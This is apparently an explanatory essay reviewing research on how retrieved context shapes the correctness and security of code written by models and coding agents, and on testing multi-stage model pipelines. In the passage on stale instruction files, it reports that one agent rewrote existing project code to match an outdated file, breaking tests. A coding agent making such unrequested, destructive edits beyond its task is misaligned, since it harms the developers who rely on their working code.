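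Code that resembles the request isn't always the code that the new function needs. In *Rivet*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a function that tests whether a value can be stored as JSON, a common data format. A search for similar text returns other code about JSON, but it can miss the project's helper functions, which the new function should reuse, and the places that call the new function, which determine what it must return. Their method first finds the files where the task probably belongs, then follows those files' imports, calls and configuration settings. With the same token limits, it raised the share of functions that passed their tests by an average of 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points over the strongest of eight alternatives.

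### The GIF reader

The shop needs its cancel function to be safe as well as to pass tests, and Yu and colleagues studied code safety. Their opening example comes from libjpeg-turbo, an open-source image library whose GIF reader once divided by zero when given an image with a width of zero. The library's readers for other formats reject such images.

Yu and colleagues deleted the faulty part of the GIF reader and asked GPT-5.4 to write it again. The request described how to read the image's dimensions but didn't mention that they could be zero. They kept the model, task and prompt the same and changed only the selection of other code from the repository.

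Four of the selections contained no check for zero dimensions. With each, the model's code passed every functional test, but a zero-width GIF exploited it in every run. A fifth selection happened to include the reader for Targa, another image format, which checks for zero dimensions. The model reproduced the check in its GIF reader, and the code was secure in every run.

In the earlier notation, x stayed the same and c changed. The functional tests could not detect the difference, because all five versions read ordinary GIFs correctly.

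The fifth method found the check partly by luck, because it retrieves similar code and could just as well have retrieved a reader without a check. Yu and colleagues picked the case as an illustration, with only three runs per selection, so it shows that the effect exists but not how common it is.

### The same test on 145 tasks

The CASE-Bench benchmark measures how common this is, using 145 tasks based on 144 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Each task uses the last version of the project before the fix, without the code that the fix changed. It includes a description of what the missing code should do, which doesn't name any attack or defence. Six models wrote the code three times under each condition.

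The experiment tested 13 methods of building a context, plus six controls. Eleven of the methods select code to help the model write code that works, and two select code to help it write code that is secure. A program then built each piece of generated code, ran functional tests on it and attacked it with a working exploit.

Functional tests and an exploit test are both necessary. With an exploit test alone, a function that rejects every request would count as secure. Even with both, "secure" means only that the code passed the functional tests and resisted one known exploit. On 40 tasks, Yu and colleagues also tried variants of the exploit, which succeeded against 7.3% of the code that had resisted the original.

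The table shows some of the results, as percentages of all attempts. The last two columns add up to the first.

| What the model read | Works | Works but exploitable | Works and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target file only | 56.9 | 44.3 | 12.6 |
| Plus up to 128,000 tokens of the repository | 60.9 | 48.8 | 12.1 |
| Plus the selection that gave the most working code | 65.1 | 50.2 | 14.9 |
| Plus code that Claude Code selected | 63.8 | 47.5 | 16.3 |
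| Plus the path of untrusted input and the checks along it | 61.2 | 43.1 | 18.1 |
| Plus the security-relevant code that experts marked | 62.3 | 37.5 | 24.8 |

The selection that gave the most working code raised the working-code score by 8.2 points, but exploitable code accounted for 5.9 of those points. None of the 11 methods aimed at working code made a statistically reliable difference to security. They may have had smaller effects, because the study could reliably detect only differences of about 5.6 points or more.

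The code that experts selected averaged 2,700 tokens and nearly doubled the share of secure code, while 118,000 tokens of repository code did not increase it. The experts had to make their selection by hand, so a product could not offer the result in the last row today. Automatically tracing untrusted input achieved a little under half of the gain.

Every task comes from a place where human programmers had already made a security mistake, and the models weren't told that security was at stake. The low percentages in the last column therefore don't describe ordinary programming.

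### Changing one piece of code at a time

The selection methods differ in many ways at once, so Yu and colleagues also edited single elements of a context. They did this with three of the models, starting from the experts' selection. Here, a safeguard is any code that enforces or defines a security rule.

| Edit to the context | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Remove the project's safe version of a function | 8.1 less secure code |
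| Remove the code that validates input | 6.7 less secure code |
| Remove the code that states who may do what | 5.2 less secure code |
| Remove the code showing what callers guarantee | 3.9 less secure code |
| Give the safeguard a neutral name | 3.1 less secure code |
| Insert one insecure example | 6.3 more exploitable code |
| Insert irrelevant code of the same length | 0.6 more exploitable code |

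Replacing a removed safeguard with irrelevant code of equal length in the same position still lowered the rate of secure code by 3.6 to 7.7 points, so the loss comes from the missing content. Some of the loss is not about security, because the new code may also need the safe version of a function in order to work. Between 56% and 62% of the lost secure results became working but exploitable code, and the rest stopped working.

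The insecure example made the model's code less secure even though the safeguard was still in the context. Irrelevant code did little harm here, and even 32,000 tokens of it raised the share of exploitable code by no more than 0.9 points. The safeguard's position mattered more in longer contexts. Moving it to the middle lowered the share of secure code by 0.6 points in a 4,000-token context and by 5.9 points in a 64,000-token one.

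Models are sensitive to wording inside code, including function names. Giving a function called `check_permission` a neutral name does not change what it does, and the model could still read its body. Renaming nevertheless lowered scores by 4.6 points on web tasks and 1.2 points on memory-safety tasks, so models seem to rely partly on names to recognise a permission check.

Retrieving more code can also make a context more likely to include an insecure example. With the method that found the Targa reader, the share of secure code rose from 13.5% with no retrieved code to 16.6% with 8,000 tokens, then fell to 14.6% with 32,000. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the share of contexts that included an insecure example grew from 41% to 90%.

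#### How strongly models copy bad examples

Newer models copy insecure code too. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested coding agents running five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects (*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, 2026). The two tasks in each pair differed only in the security of similar code elsewhere in the repository. With every model, agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was less secure, by 35.4 points on average.

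This gap is much larger than the 6.3 points above, but the two figures measure different things. Sun and colleagues compared a good example with a bad one, so their figure combines the good example's benefit with the bad one's harm. Yu and colleagues added a bad example to a context that already contained a safeguard. How closely the existing code resembles the new code also seems to matter. In a second experiment, agents wrote a web application in a repository that already held other, independent applications. When those applications had flaws, the share of correct and secure code was only 3.4 points lower than when there were no other applications.

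When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time, so they evidently had the knowledge to avoid many of these mistakes. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence by itself, but here it agrees with the paired comparison. Instructions to be careful about security reduced the copying but did not stop it.

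*SoK* (2025) found little copying when it gave six models either vulnerable functions or patched ones, each at most 2,000 characters long. Vulnerable examples raised the rate at which models reproduced the flaw by 1.0 to 5.5%, but none of the increases was statistically significant. The top of that range isn't far from the 6.3 points that Yu and colleagues measured, so the two studies may differ less in the size of the effect than in the strength of the evidence for it.

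### What coding agents looked at

An agent that can search the whole repository might find the safeguards itself. Yu and colleagues recorded 1,305 runs of two agents, SWE-agent and Claude Code, on the same 145 tasks. The agents could explore and run the entire project but could edit only the missing part.

The models read between 127,000 and 204,000 tokens per run on average, but saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. On tasks where the repository contained an insecure example, they saw such an example in 43% to 51% of runs. Most of their search queries (71%) named something functional, such as a file format, while 9% named a security concept. This is a reasonable way to search when the request is only to make a feature work, which is how developers usually phrase their requests.

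The agents produced 2.7 to 7.1 points more working code than the best selection method using the same model. Their share of secure code changed by −1.3 to +0.5 points.

The agent produced secure code in 34.5% of the runs where it saw and used the safeguard, against 12.7% of the runs where it never saw it. Yu and colleagues still found this association after allowing for differences between tasks, which might otherwise have explained it, and the results of editing single elements are consistent with it. But in 41% of the runs where the agent saw the safeguard, it didn't use it, and only 15.8% of that 41% ended in secure code.

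For the bug-fixing benchmark *ContextBench* (2026), experts marked the code needed to resolve each of 1,136 issues. On a subset of 500, GPT-5 retrieved 61% of the marked lines, and only 30% of the lines it retrieved were marked. Agents often opened the right code but didn't use it in the final change. The fact that an agent opened a file is therefore poor evidence that the file influenced the code the agent wrote.

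### Leaving out the rest of the file

Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict all this, namely that the code around an edit hardly matters. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that count as resolved when the project's tests pass. It took all 70 usable issues whose fix touches at least two files, and gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the files that needed changing in three versions:

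- The whole files, averaging 25,400 tokens.
- The code to be edited in full, with the rest of each file reduced to a skeleton of class and function names, parameters and the like (8,600 tokens).
- The code to be edited in full, with the rest deleted (6,900 tokens).

The model resolved 19 issues with whole files, 23 with skeletons and 25 with the rest deleted. Sam-Bodden predicted before the experiment that skeletons would do better than deletion, and reported in print that the prediction was wrong.

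Whole files did worst, but that comparison isn't quite fair because only the two shorter versions showed the model where to make the edit. Skeletons and deletion can be compared directly, since both included the same hint.

#### What 70 issues can show

Only the issues on which the two versions had different outcomes help to compare them. There were ten. Skeletons alone succeeded on four, and deletion alone on six. If the versions were equally good, each of these ten would be like a coin toss. The only split more even than 4 to 6 is 5 to 5, which has a probability of 252/1,024, so the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed is

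p = 1 − 252/1,024 = 0.75.

A high p-value means that the result would be unsurprising if there were no difference, but a difference may still exist. Skeletons would have had to win at least nine of the ten disagreements to bring p below 0.05, since winning eight gives 0.11. Winning nine is a net gain of eight issues out of 70, or 11 percentage points. From the published counts, an approximate 95% interval for the effect of skeletons runs from 12 points worse than deletion to 6 points better. These results make a large benefit unlikely, but they don't rule out one about the size that Yu and colleagues found for single safeguards.

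Run-to-run variation makes the comparison even less certain. When Sam-Bodden repeated the deletion version with the same inputs at temperature 0, the model resolved 23 issues instead of 25, and six outcomes changed. This variation could account for many of the ten disagreements between skeletons and deletion. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) estimated by simulation that a similar experiment on coding agents would need roughly 120 to 200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

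#### Whether the two studies conflict

Even a much larger version of this experiment could produce results consistent with *A.S.E 2.0*, because the two measure different outcomes. SWE-bench counts an issue as resolved when functional tests pass. All five versions of the GIF reader would have scored the same by that standard, including the four that an attacker could exploit with a zero-width image.

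Skeletons also leave out the kind of content that mattered in the GIF case. The skeleton of the Targa reader would list its functions but not the line inside one of them that rejects a width of zero. In another of Sam-Bodden's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of classes and answered 27 of 45 questions about how they behave. It answered 6 when it read only signatures and short descriptions, and 4 when it read summaries. Summaries by a large model were no more useful than summaries by a very small one. So if skeletons and deletion both remove the relevant lines, a tie between them is weak evidence about whether those lines matter.

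The missing code also came from different places. Sam-Bodden removed parts of the files being edited, whereas in *A.S.E 2.0* the model always had the whole target file, and the added code came mostly from elsewhere. The functional results are in some tension, since the right code from other files did help models write working functions in the experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues. But those tasks asked models to write missing code from a description, while most SWE-bench issues ask for a change to existing code. Existing code shows which helpers the project uses and what callers expect, so the model has less to learn from other files.

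Sam-Bodden limits the result to a model that answers in one go without running anything. An agent that can run the tests and open more files may recover from a missing piece, but it may also find a bad example.

### Instruction files

Developers can also add files to a repository for agents to read. These files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, describe the project and list build commands and coding rules. The harness adds the file to the context at the start of every session, so it is present for every function the model writes. More than 60,000 public repositories have such a file.

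*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instruction files in a repository help coding agents. It ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 SWE-bench issues from popular Python projects, and on 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had committed an instruction file. The table compares results for each kind of file with results for no file.

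| File and tasks | Success, in points | p-value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-generated file, 300 issues | −0.5 | 0.87 | +20% |
| Model-generated file, 138 tasks | −2.0 | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developers' own file, 138 tasks | +2.4 | 0.21 | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Generated files clearly increased cost.

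The instruction files changed how the agents worked. With a file present, they ran more tests, searched more and read more. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. The repository overview that most files contain didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with an overview, because it searched for the instruction file and reread it even though the text was already in its context.

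Studies disagree on whether an AGENTS.md file makes a coding agent more efficient. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex agent with and without the file on 124 code changes of at most 100 lines each. The file lowered the median running time by 28.6% and the median number of output tokens by 16.6%, but they didn't check whether the resulting code was correct. Gloaguen and colleagues measured money and steps instead of time and tokens, but neither this difference nor the small size of the tasks fully explains why the two studies found opposite effects.

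One of Khatri's experiments suggests that an instruction file's effect may depend on its content. Across 17 tasks, instruction files had no detectable effect on correctness for either Claude Code or Codex. But one repository's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning in its context, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7. An instruction to run more tests would presumably make tasks take longer.

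#### When the file contradicts the code

An instruction file can become outdated as the project changes. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) made 40 small Python projects in which the file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another, such as printing messages instead of logging them. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project.

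The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the contradiction between the file and the code in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation. With it, 91.4% of choices followed the code, and the rewriting stopped. Xu and Wu think agents prefer the file because the harness presents it as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to trust less. This result fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, since an explicit instruction to follow the code might work whatever the reason agents preferred the file.

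Models don't always follow the instructions in a prompt. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports 67.0% compliance when the rules in AGENTS.md were only in the prompt, and 88.3% when a tool turned them into automatic checks outside the model.

### Which properties depend on code elsewhere

Code style depends heavily on what else is in the context. When Xu and Wu told agents which source to follow, the agents almost completely reversed their choices between two conventions, even though the feature request was the same. Agents also follow the instruction file closely in how they work, including which tools they use and how many tests they run.

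Showing a model code from other files modestly raises the chance that the code it writes will work. In *A.S.E 2.0*, models wrote working code in 57% of attempts when given only the description and the target file, and in 65% when also given the best selection of other code. The gain comes from facts the model can't guess, such as the name of a project's helper function or the value a caller expects.

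How much surrounding code improves the security of the code a model writes depends on where the necessary rule is. Yu and colleagues sorted their tasks by the rule's location and measured how many points each selection of surrounding code added to the secure-code score, compared with giving the model only the target file.

| What a secure solution needs | Tasks | Best selection aimed at working code | Tracing untrusted input | Experts' selection |
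|---|---|---|---|---|
| General programming knowledge | 41 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| A function that the project provides | 67 | +6.4 | +6.8 | +14.8 |
| A rule specific to the repository | 37 | +0.8 | +7.4 | +17.0 |

A model can add a general check, such as a limit on input length, without seeing the rest of the project. It has to be shown any rule that exists only in another file, and a search for similar code almost never finds such rules.

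OpenEMR, a medical-records program, once let any logged-in user amend a patient's record. The page for doing this should have required a permission that appeared in only one other file, and the most similar pages had no check at all. The six models made 18 attempts under each condition. None was secure when the models saw only the target file, and at most three were secure with any context selected to help the code work. One method added general security advice instead. The resulting code either checked only that the user was logged in, which doesn't stop the attack, or required administrator rights, which locks out the doctors who need the page. With the context the experts selected, 12 attempts were secure. Another four contained the right check but ran it after the program had processed the request.

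The shop's cancel function is a task of the same kind. If the developers test the assistant by giving it only the request and the file to edit, they will learn a fair amount about whether it can write code that cancels orders, but very little about whether that code checks who owns the order, even if one of their tests tries to cancel somebody else's. The assistant might fail that test but pass in the real repository because it finds the address function, which has an ownership check. Or it might pass the test because the target file happens to contain a check, then leave the check out of the next file it edits because it copies the invoice function.

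## Whether results on components predict the whole system

Component tests can mislead, as the cancel function shows, but without them a team would have trouble locating faults in its system. Suppose an end-to-end test fails because the shop's system never started the return when a customer asked to return her blender. The retriever may have fetched the wrong page, the template may have dropped a passage, the model may have misread the policy, or the parser may have lost the action. Component tests can narrow down the cause within minutes, and those that don't call a model should give the same result every time.

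### The case for component tests

Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, draw on work at BMW and Amazon Web Services. They argue that developers mostly test agents from the user's point of view, and that such tests are slow, expensive, hard to automate and uninformative about causes. Their framework adapts three tools from ordinary software testing:

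- Traces: the harness records each operation in a turn of the conversation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its details and timing.
- Stand-in replies: a small program with the same interface as the model returns replies that the developers wrote in advance. It answers at once, costs nothing per token and always returns the same thing. Programmers call it a mock.
- Assertions: the test compares the trace with what should have happened, and fails if, say, the agent never called the order lookup.

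One of their case studies is a prototype assistant for drivers. In one test, a driver asks for winter tyres and suggests next Monday. Scripted replies stand in for the model at the start, greeting the driver, looking up the customer and the car, and reporting that the car is fine. The real model then takes over. To pass, it has to list the available appointments and book the right one, giving "install winter tires" as the reason. Nobody has to judge the wording of the reply, so this kind of test also works in other languages once someone translates the driver's messages.

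The same test checks that the agent called the vehicle-status tool. But that call came from a stand-in reply, so the check covers the harness and the tool, and not the model's judgement. Only the assertions about appointments test what the model chose to do, and they do so after a history the developers wrote. Kohl and colleagues warn that testing with a stand-in for every interacting part gives no real insight into the integration.

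Their other published case is an agent that helps engineers find the causes of cloud failures. The developers scripted the outputs of the agent's tools, such as logs from a system with a deleted network rule, and checked whether the agent found the cause. This meant they didn't have to build a broken cloud account for each test. Other tests check that the agent reads the system's architecture before its error logs, because many services produce similar errors. The reported benefits (faster diagnosis, cheaper tests) are the developers' impressions, and Kohl and colleagues say that measuring them would take a large comparative study.

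The evidence that component tests find real faults is firmer. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates tests for harness code that depends on a model's output, such as code that reads a tool call and runs the tool. Its tests found 122 bugs in ten widely used open-source agents, and 88 of those bugs were previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted.

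The tool first works out what data structure, existing state and order of calls the parts of a harness require of each other. Without this information, a stand-in may create a situation that can't occur in the product. For instance, a test of the shop's parser is of little use if the stand-in reply lacks a field that the harness always adds. When Xiong and colleagues tried the tool on 250 past bugs in the agents, it detected 43 and missed the other 207. The best of four general-purpose test generators detected 2.

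### What teams test in practice

In the 2025 study by Magalhaes and colleagues, student teams tested mostly by hand and often discovered integration bugs only when they tried the full system or deployed it. Typical problems were mismatched data formats, failed calls to the model's provider, and unhandled errors. Some teams responded with tests that checked a reply's structure but let its content vary, and with code that retried or used a fallback when a reply had the wrong structure.

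These bugs are evidence for both sides. The teams found them late because they had tested the parts separately or hardly at all, but many were ordinary coding errors that a test with a malformed stand-in reply would have exposed.

Established projects also have gaps in their tests. Xiong and colleagues found that agents' existing tests ran an average of 44% of the lines of model-dependent code, ranging from 5% in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code. They also used mutation testing, which inserts small artificial faults into the code and counts how many make a test fail. The tests caught 34% of the faults on average. Even Kimi Code's tests caught only 71%, since a test can run a line without checking what it does. Tests covered simple decisions, such as whether to allow a tool call, better than decisions about how to coordinate an agent's steps.

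*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that tests of boundary cases, attacks or failures over several tool calls remain rare. The study could count only the tests in the repositories, and some teams may test privately. Still, if a product fails after passing its tests, the failure is weak evidence against component testing when those tests covered little of the relevant code.

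### Why two good stages can make a poor system

The main objection to component tests is that they measure success on inputs somebody chose, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't remove it. Suppose the shop splits the refund decision between two model calls. The first condenses the conversation into a short case note, and the second uses the note to decide. In component tests, 98% of the first call's notes are accurate, and the second call decides correctly on 98% of the notes that the developers wrote to test it. Multiplying these rates gives 96%.

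In the product, though, the second call never reads the developers' notes. Those always mention whether the customer has opened the item, because the developers know that the policy depends on it. The model's notes are accurate but sometimes leave this out, and the second call gets only 80% of them right. Let A mean that the note is accurate and B that the decision is correct. If the second call can't rescue an inaccurate note, the system's success rate is

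P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = 0.98 × 0.80 = 78.4%.

P(B | A) is the second call's success rate on accurate notes written by the first call. The component test instead measured its success rate on notes written by the developers, so repeating the test would only make the estimate of that rate more precise. Even if the second call succeeded every time the first call's notes were inaccurate, the system's overall success rate would be only 80.4%.

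In a longer chain, each stage's success rate depends on what all the earlier stages produced. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis mainly about attacks, gives a simpler formula. If each of d stages fails with probability V, the chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − V)^d. By this formula, a chain of ten stages that each fail 2% of the time would fail 18.3% of the time. The formula assumes that all stages have the same failure rate, fail independently, and never correct each other's mistakes. If the same difficult cases cause several stages to fail, the chain fails less often than the formula predicts. V also has to be the failure rate inside the running chain, which the shop's component tests didn't measure.

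### The Decomposition Tax

The 80% above is invented. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy a real chain of model calls can lose when each stage reads only what the previous one wrote. They tested 21 open-weight models, with 1 to 24 billion parameters, on 200 problems each from GSM-Hard (a harder version of the school problems in GSM8K) and MATH-500 (competition problems).

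Their main pipeline has four stages. The first reads the problem and lists "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". The second turns this list into expressions to compute, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format. A problem of this type might be to find the price of a blender that costs twice as much as a kettle, when the two together cost £90. The first stage could follow its instruction and write "2; £90; find the price of the blender". Nothing in this list is false, but it leaves out what the 2 refers to and that £90 is the total, which the next stage needs.

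Bu and colleagues ran the pipeline in several versions with the same model, stage instructions and limit on output length:

- Strict: each later stage reads only the previous stage's output.
- Full: each later stage also reads the original problem.
- One-stage: only one chosen stage also reads the original problem.

The "tax" is the full version's accuracy minus the strict version's. Each model also received the whole problem in a single call. The table shows the largest loss in the main tests, followed by results for the three newest models, all on MATH-500.

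| Model | Strict | Full | Tax, in points | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 40.5 | 79.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 37.0 | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 22.5 | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 10.0 | 71.0% |

Of the 20 models that ran this pipeline with the same output limit, 17 had a loss on MATH-500 whose 95% interval excluded zero, and 16 did on GSM-Hard.

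The full version gives each stage both more information and more text. To separate the effects of the two, Bu and colleagues kept the problem's layout but replaced all but at most one of its words with blanks. On GSM-Hard, this recovered none of the lost accuracy for any of the three models they tried, though it added at least 60% as many extra tokens as the real problem did. Rigid scoring, which is often suspected in studies of prompt sensitivity, wasn't responsible either, since the scoring program could read at least 95.5% of the answers in every MATH-500 comparison at the standard output limit. Bu and colleagues didn't test whether the strict version would match the full version if it could use the same number of tokens for further reasoning.

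#### Tracing the loss to one interface

The 40.5 points are the total for the whole pipeline. To find where such a loss occurs, Bu and colleagues built another pipeline in which the first stage restated the problem with its relationships and the second condensed it to a list, so information should disappear between the second and third stages. With gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing the problem to every later stage raised accuracy by 25.0 points. Showing it only to the third stage raised accuracy by 23.5 points, while showing it only to the second lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

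Giving the second stage the original problem helps little because that stage still has to write a condensed list, which is all the third stage reads. On both benchmarks, all seven models tested did better when the third stage read the problem than when the second stage did. A developer who gives the full conversation to the earliest stage in order to help all the later ones may therefore be giving it to the wrong stage.

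In a three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues varied a single instruction that told one stage what to pass on and in what form. The wording made a big difference. The table shows the tax for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in points.

| What the stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and "every relationship stated between them" | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

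With list output, asking for the relationships lowered the tax on all nine models tested on MATH-500 and on three of four on GSM-Hard.

They also tried to predict the loss without running the pipeline. Their rule classified each interface by the instruction to the sending stage and by whether the receiving stage could reason for itself. If the receiving stage could reason, the rule predicted no loss. They fixed their predictions in advance and tested them on two new pipelines. Three of the four decisive predictions were wrong, and the fourth couldn't be scored. In one pipeline, a stage predicted to lose nothing gained 46 points with gemma-3-12B once it could read the problem. Even though they knew every instruction in the pipeline, they had to measure the loss to find out which stage it affected.

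#### How far this counts against component tests

The experiment shows that working components can lose a lot of accuracy when one passes its output to another. It doesn't directly measure how badly component tests predict system performance, because it doesn't compare component-test scores with system scores. Whether a component test catches the loss depends on what it checks. The blender list would pass a test of whether every number is correct, but fail a test of whether someone could solve the problem from the list alone. The second test would let developers find the fault without running the rest of the pipeline.

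The size of the loss may not carry over to other tasks. On a non-mathematical task about the last letters of words, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons, which covered two models. The pipeline was also a poor design for these problems. Even the full version of the main pipeline scored an average of 12 points lower than a single call and beat it in only 17 of 104 comparisons, so removing the stages would often have been the best repair.

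Products have interfaces like these, for example when a harness summarises a long history or a helper agent returns a condensed result. Passing on less can also help, as summaries did in the long searches that Xia and colleagues studied. The loss depends on whether the summary keeps what the next stage needs.

### Outputs that pass a format check

A format check wouldn't have caught the missing relationships, because the list was in the right format. In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), Vinay describes this as a general problem in which an output is valid in form but wrong for the application, later modules accept it without an error, and the cause may lie several modules upstream. The paper is a taxonomy and doesn't measure how often this happens.

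In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) tried to measure whether the evidence reaching each stage of a system is complete, grounded, consistent and usable enough for that stage's job. Rahman took 60 cases based on complaints to a US financial regulator and prepared four versions of the evidence for each: one clean, one compressed in a way that could lose details, one with items missing, and one with conflicting information. The model GLM-5.2 processed every version in three stages: a decision, an audit of that decision, and an escalation stage meant to recover from problems. The table shows how often a program could read the output and find all the required fields.

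| Evidence | Decision | Audit | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% |
| Compressed | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| Items missing | 58% | 68% | 53% |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% |

The outputs passed the format check more often when the evidence was worse, although the increases for missing items were small enough to be chance. Measuring only the format pass rate would have shown an improvement, even though the success rate fell to zero at every stage.

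But the zeros mean less than they seem to. An output counted as a success if it was readable and the model's own "validity judgment" in it was positive. Every readable output on clean evidence met this condition, and none on degraded evidence did. A model that correctly reports that its evidence is inadequate would produce exactly this pattern. All 141 readable audits of degraded cases flagged the degradation, and only six were marked for false assurance. The study therefore shows that a format check can't tell good evidence from bad, but not that wrong decisions went undetected. It also shows that detecting a problem doesn't solve it, since none of the 112 readable escalation outputs on degraded cases recovered. If the escalation stage had only the same damaged evidence to work with, it could hardly have done better.

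Multiplying the success rates of the three stages can also underestimate how often the whole system succeeds. For the clean cases, the product is 11%, or about 7 of the 60 cases, but 17 got through all three stages. Cases that produced a readable output at one stage evidently tended to do so at the others.

### Typed interfaces and compiled plans

Defenders of component tests can reply that interfaces should be stricter. A typed interface declares what kind of data a part accepts and returns, and a program rejects anything else. The shop could require the model to choose between "start a return" and "pass to a human". The parser would then never receive "refund approved", and its tests would need to cover only two actions.

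Harikumar (2026), in *PlanCompiler*, takes this further by not letting the model write code at all. The model reads a task and a library of ready-made operations, such as filtering a table or saving it to a database. It then writes a plan stating which operations to use, in what order and with what settings. Before anything runs, a checker confirms that:

- every operation exists in the library
- every connection joins operations that are in the plan
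- each operation's output type matches the next one's input type
- the plan contains no loops
- no operation is left unconnected
- each operation after the first has exactly one input
- every required setting is present.

A compiler then assembles the program from tested templates, always producing the same program from the same plan.

This compiled system, with the small model GPT-4o-mini as planner, succeeded on 278 of 300 data-processing tasks. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 202 when it wrote its own Python, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 187. A task counted as a success only if the system passed it in all three runs. Model calls cost $0.36 in total for the compiled system, $2.14 for GPT-4.1, and $18.39 for Claude.

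Harikumar built the benchmark around the library, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. About 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures came from naming a column of counts something other than "count", the name the library's counting operation always uses. Without those failures, GPT-4.1 would have succeeded on roughly 246 tasks, and the gap would have shrunk from 76 tasks to about 32. Claude succeeded on 45 of the 50 tasks that moved data into a database and back, slightly more than the compiled system's 42.

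In nine of the compiled system's 22 failures, the planner confused different kinds of data, such as a database connection and a file path, and the checker rejected the plan before it ran. The other 13 plans passed all seven checks and ran without an error, but produced the wrong output. In those plans, the planner did the counting through an operation that accepts any database query, and the checker can't analyze what the query does.

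An earlier fault in the sorting operation was similar. The sort direction was optional, so a plan could omit it and sort the wrong way without an error. Harikumar made the direction compulsory, and the checker now catches plans that omit it, but a plan that states the wrong direction would still pass. Likewise, a typed interface can stop the shop's model from sending an unknown action, but it would not stop the model from choosing "pass to a human" when the customer is entitled to start a return, because that action is also valid.

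### A bound for a retriever and a model

Another reply is mathematical. If developers know how sensitive each part is, they may be able to limit how sensitive the whole can be. Maloyan proves such a limit for a retriever followed by a model, like the shop's assistant:

K_system ≤ K_docs × K_retriever + K_query.

Each K is a Lipschitz constant, the largest amount by which an output can change per unit of change in the input. It requires a way to measure the distance between two questions, two sets of documents and two answers. Given these measures:

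- K_retriever limits how far the retrieved documents can change when the question changes.
- K_docs limits how far the answer can change when the documents change and the question stays the same.
- K_query limits how far the answer can change when the question changes and the documents stay the same.
- K_system limits how far the answer can change when the question changes and the retriever responds to it.

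The proof goes from the old question to the new one in two steps. Let δ be the distance between the questions. The first step keeps the old question but swaps in the documents retrieved for the new one. The documents change by at most K_retriever × δ, so the answer changes by at most K_docs × K_retriever × δ. The second step keeps those documents and swaps in the new question, which changes the answer by at most K_query × δ. The total change in the answer is at most the sum of these two bounds.

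With K_retriever = 2, K_docs = 0.5 and K_query = 1, the system's constant is at most 2. A rewording of size 0.1 can then change the answer by at most 0.2. If it takes a change of 1 to turn a refund into a refusal, no rewording this small can reverse a decision.

Real retrievers are unlikely to have such a small constant. Suppose the shop's retriever returns five passages, and a rewording of size 0.01 replaces one of them with another. The Jaccard distance between two sets is one minus the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items. Here the sets share four of six distinct passages, so the distance is 1 − 4/6 = 1/3, and K_retriever is at least 33. If replacing one passage can also reverse a refund decision, K_docs is at least 1 ÷ 1/3 = 3. The product is then at least 100. The bound still holds, but it rules nothing out for a rewording of size 0.01, because it allows even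 a complete reversal.

Multiplying worst cases can also overstate the risk. For example, the retriever may be unstable only on questions about delivery, while the model's decisions depend on single passages only on questions about refunds. No single request would trigger both weaknesses, but the bound multiplies them as if one could.

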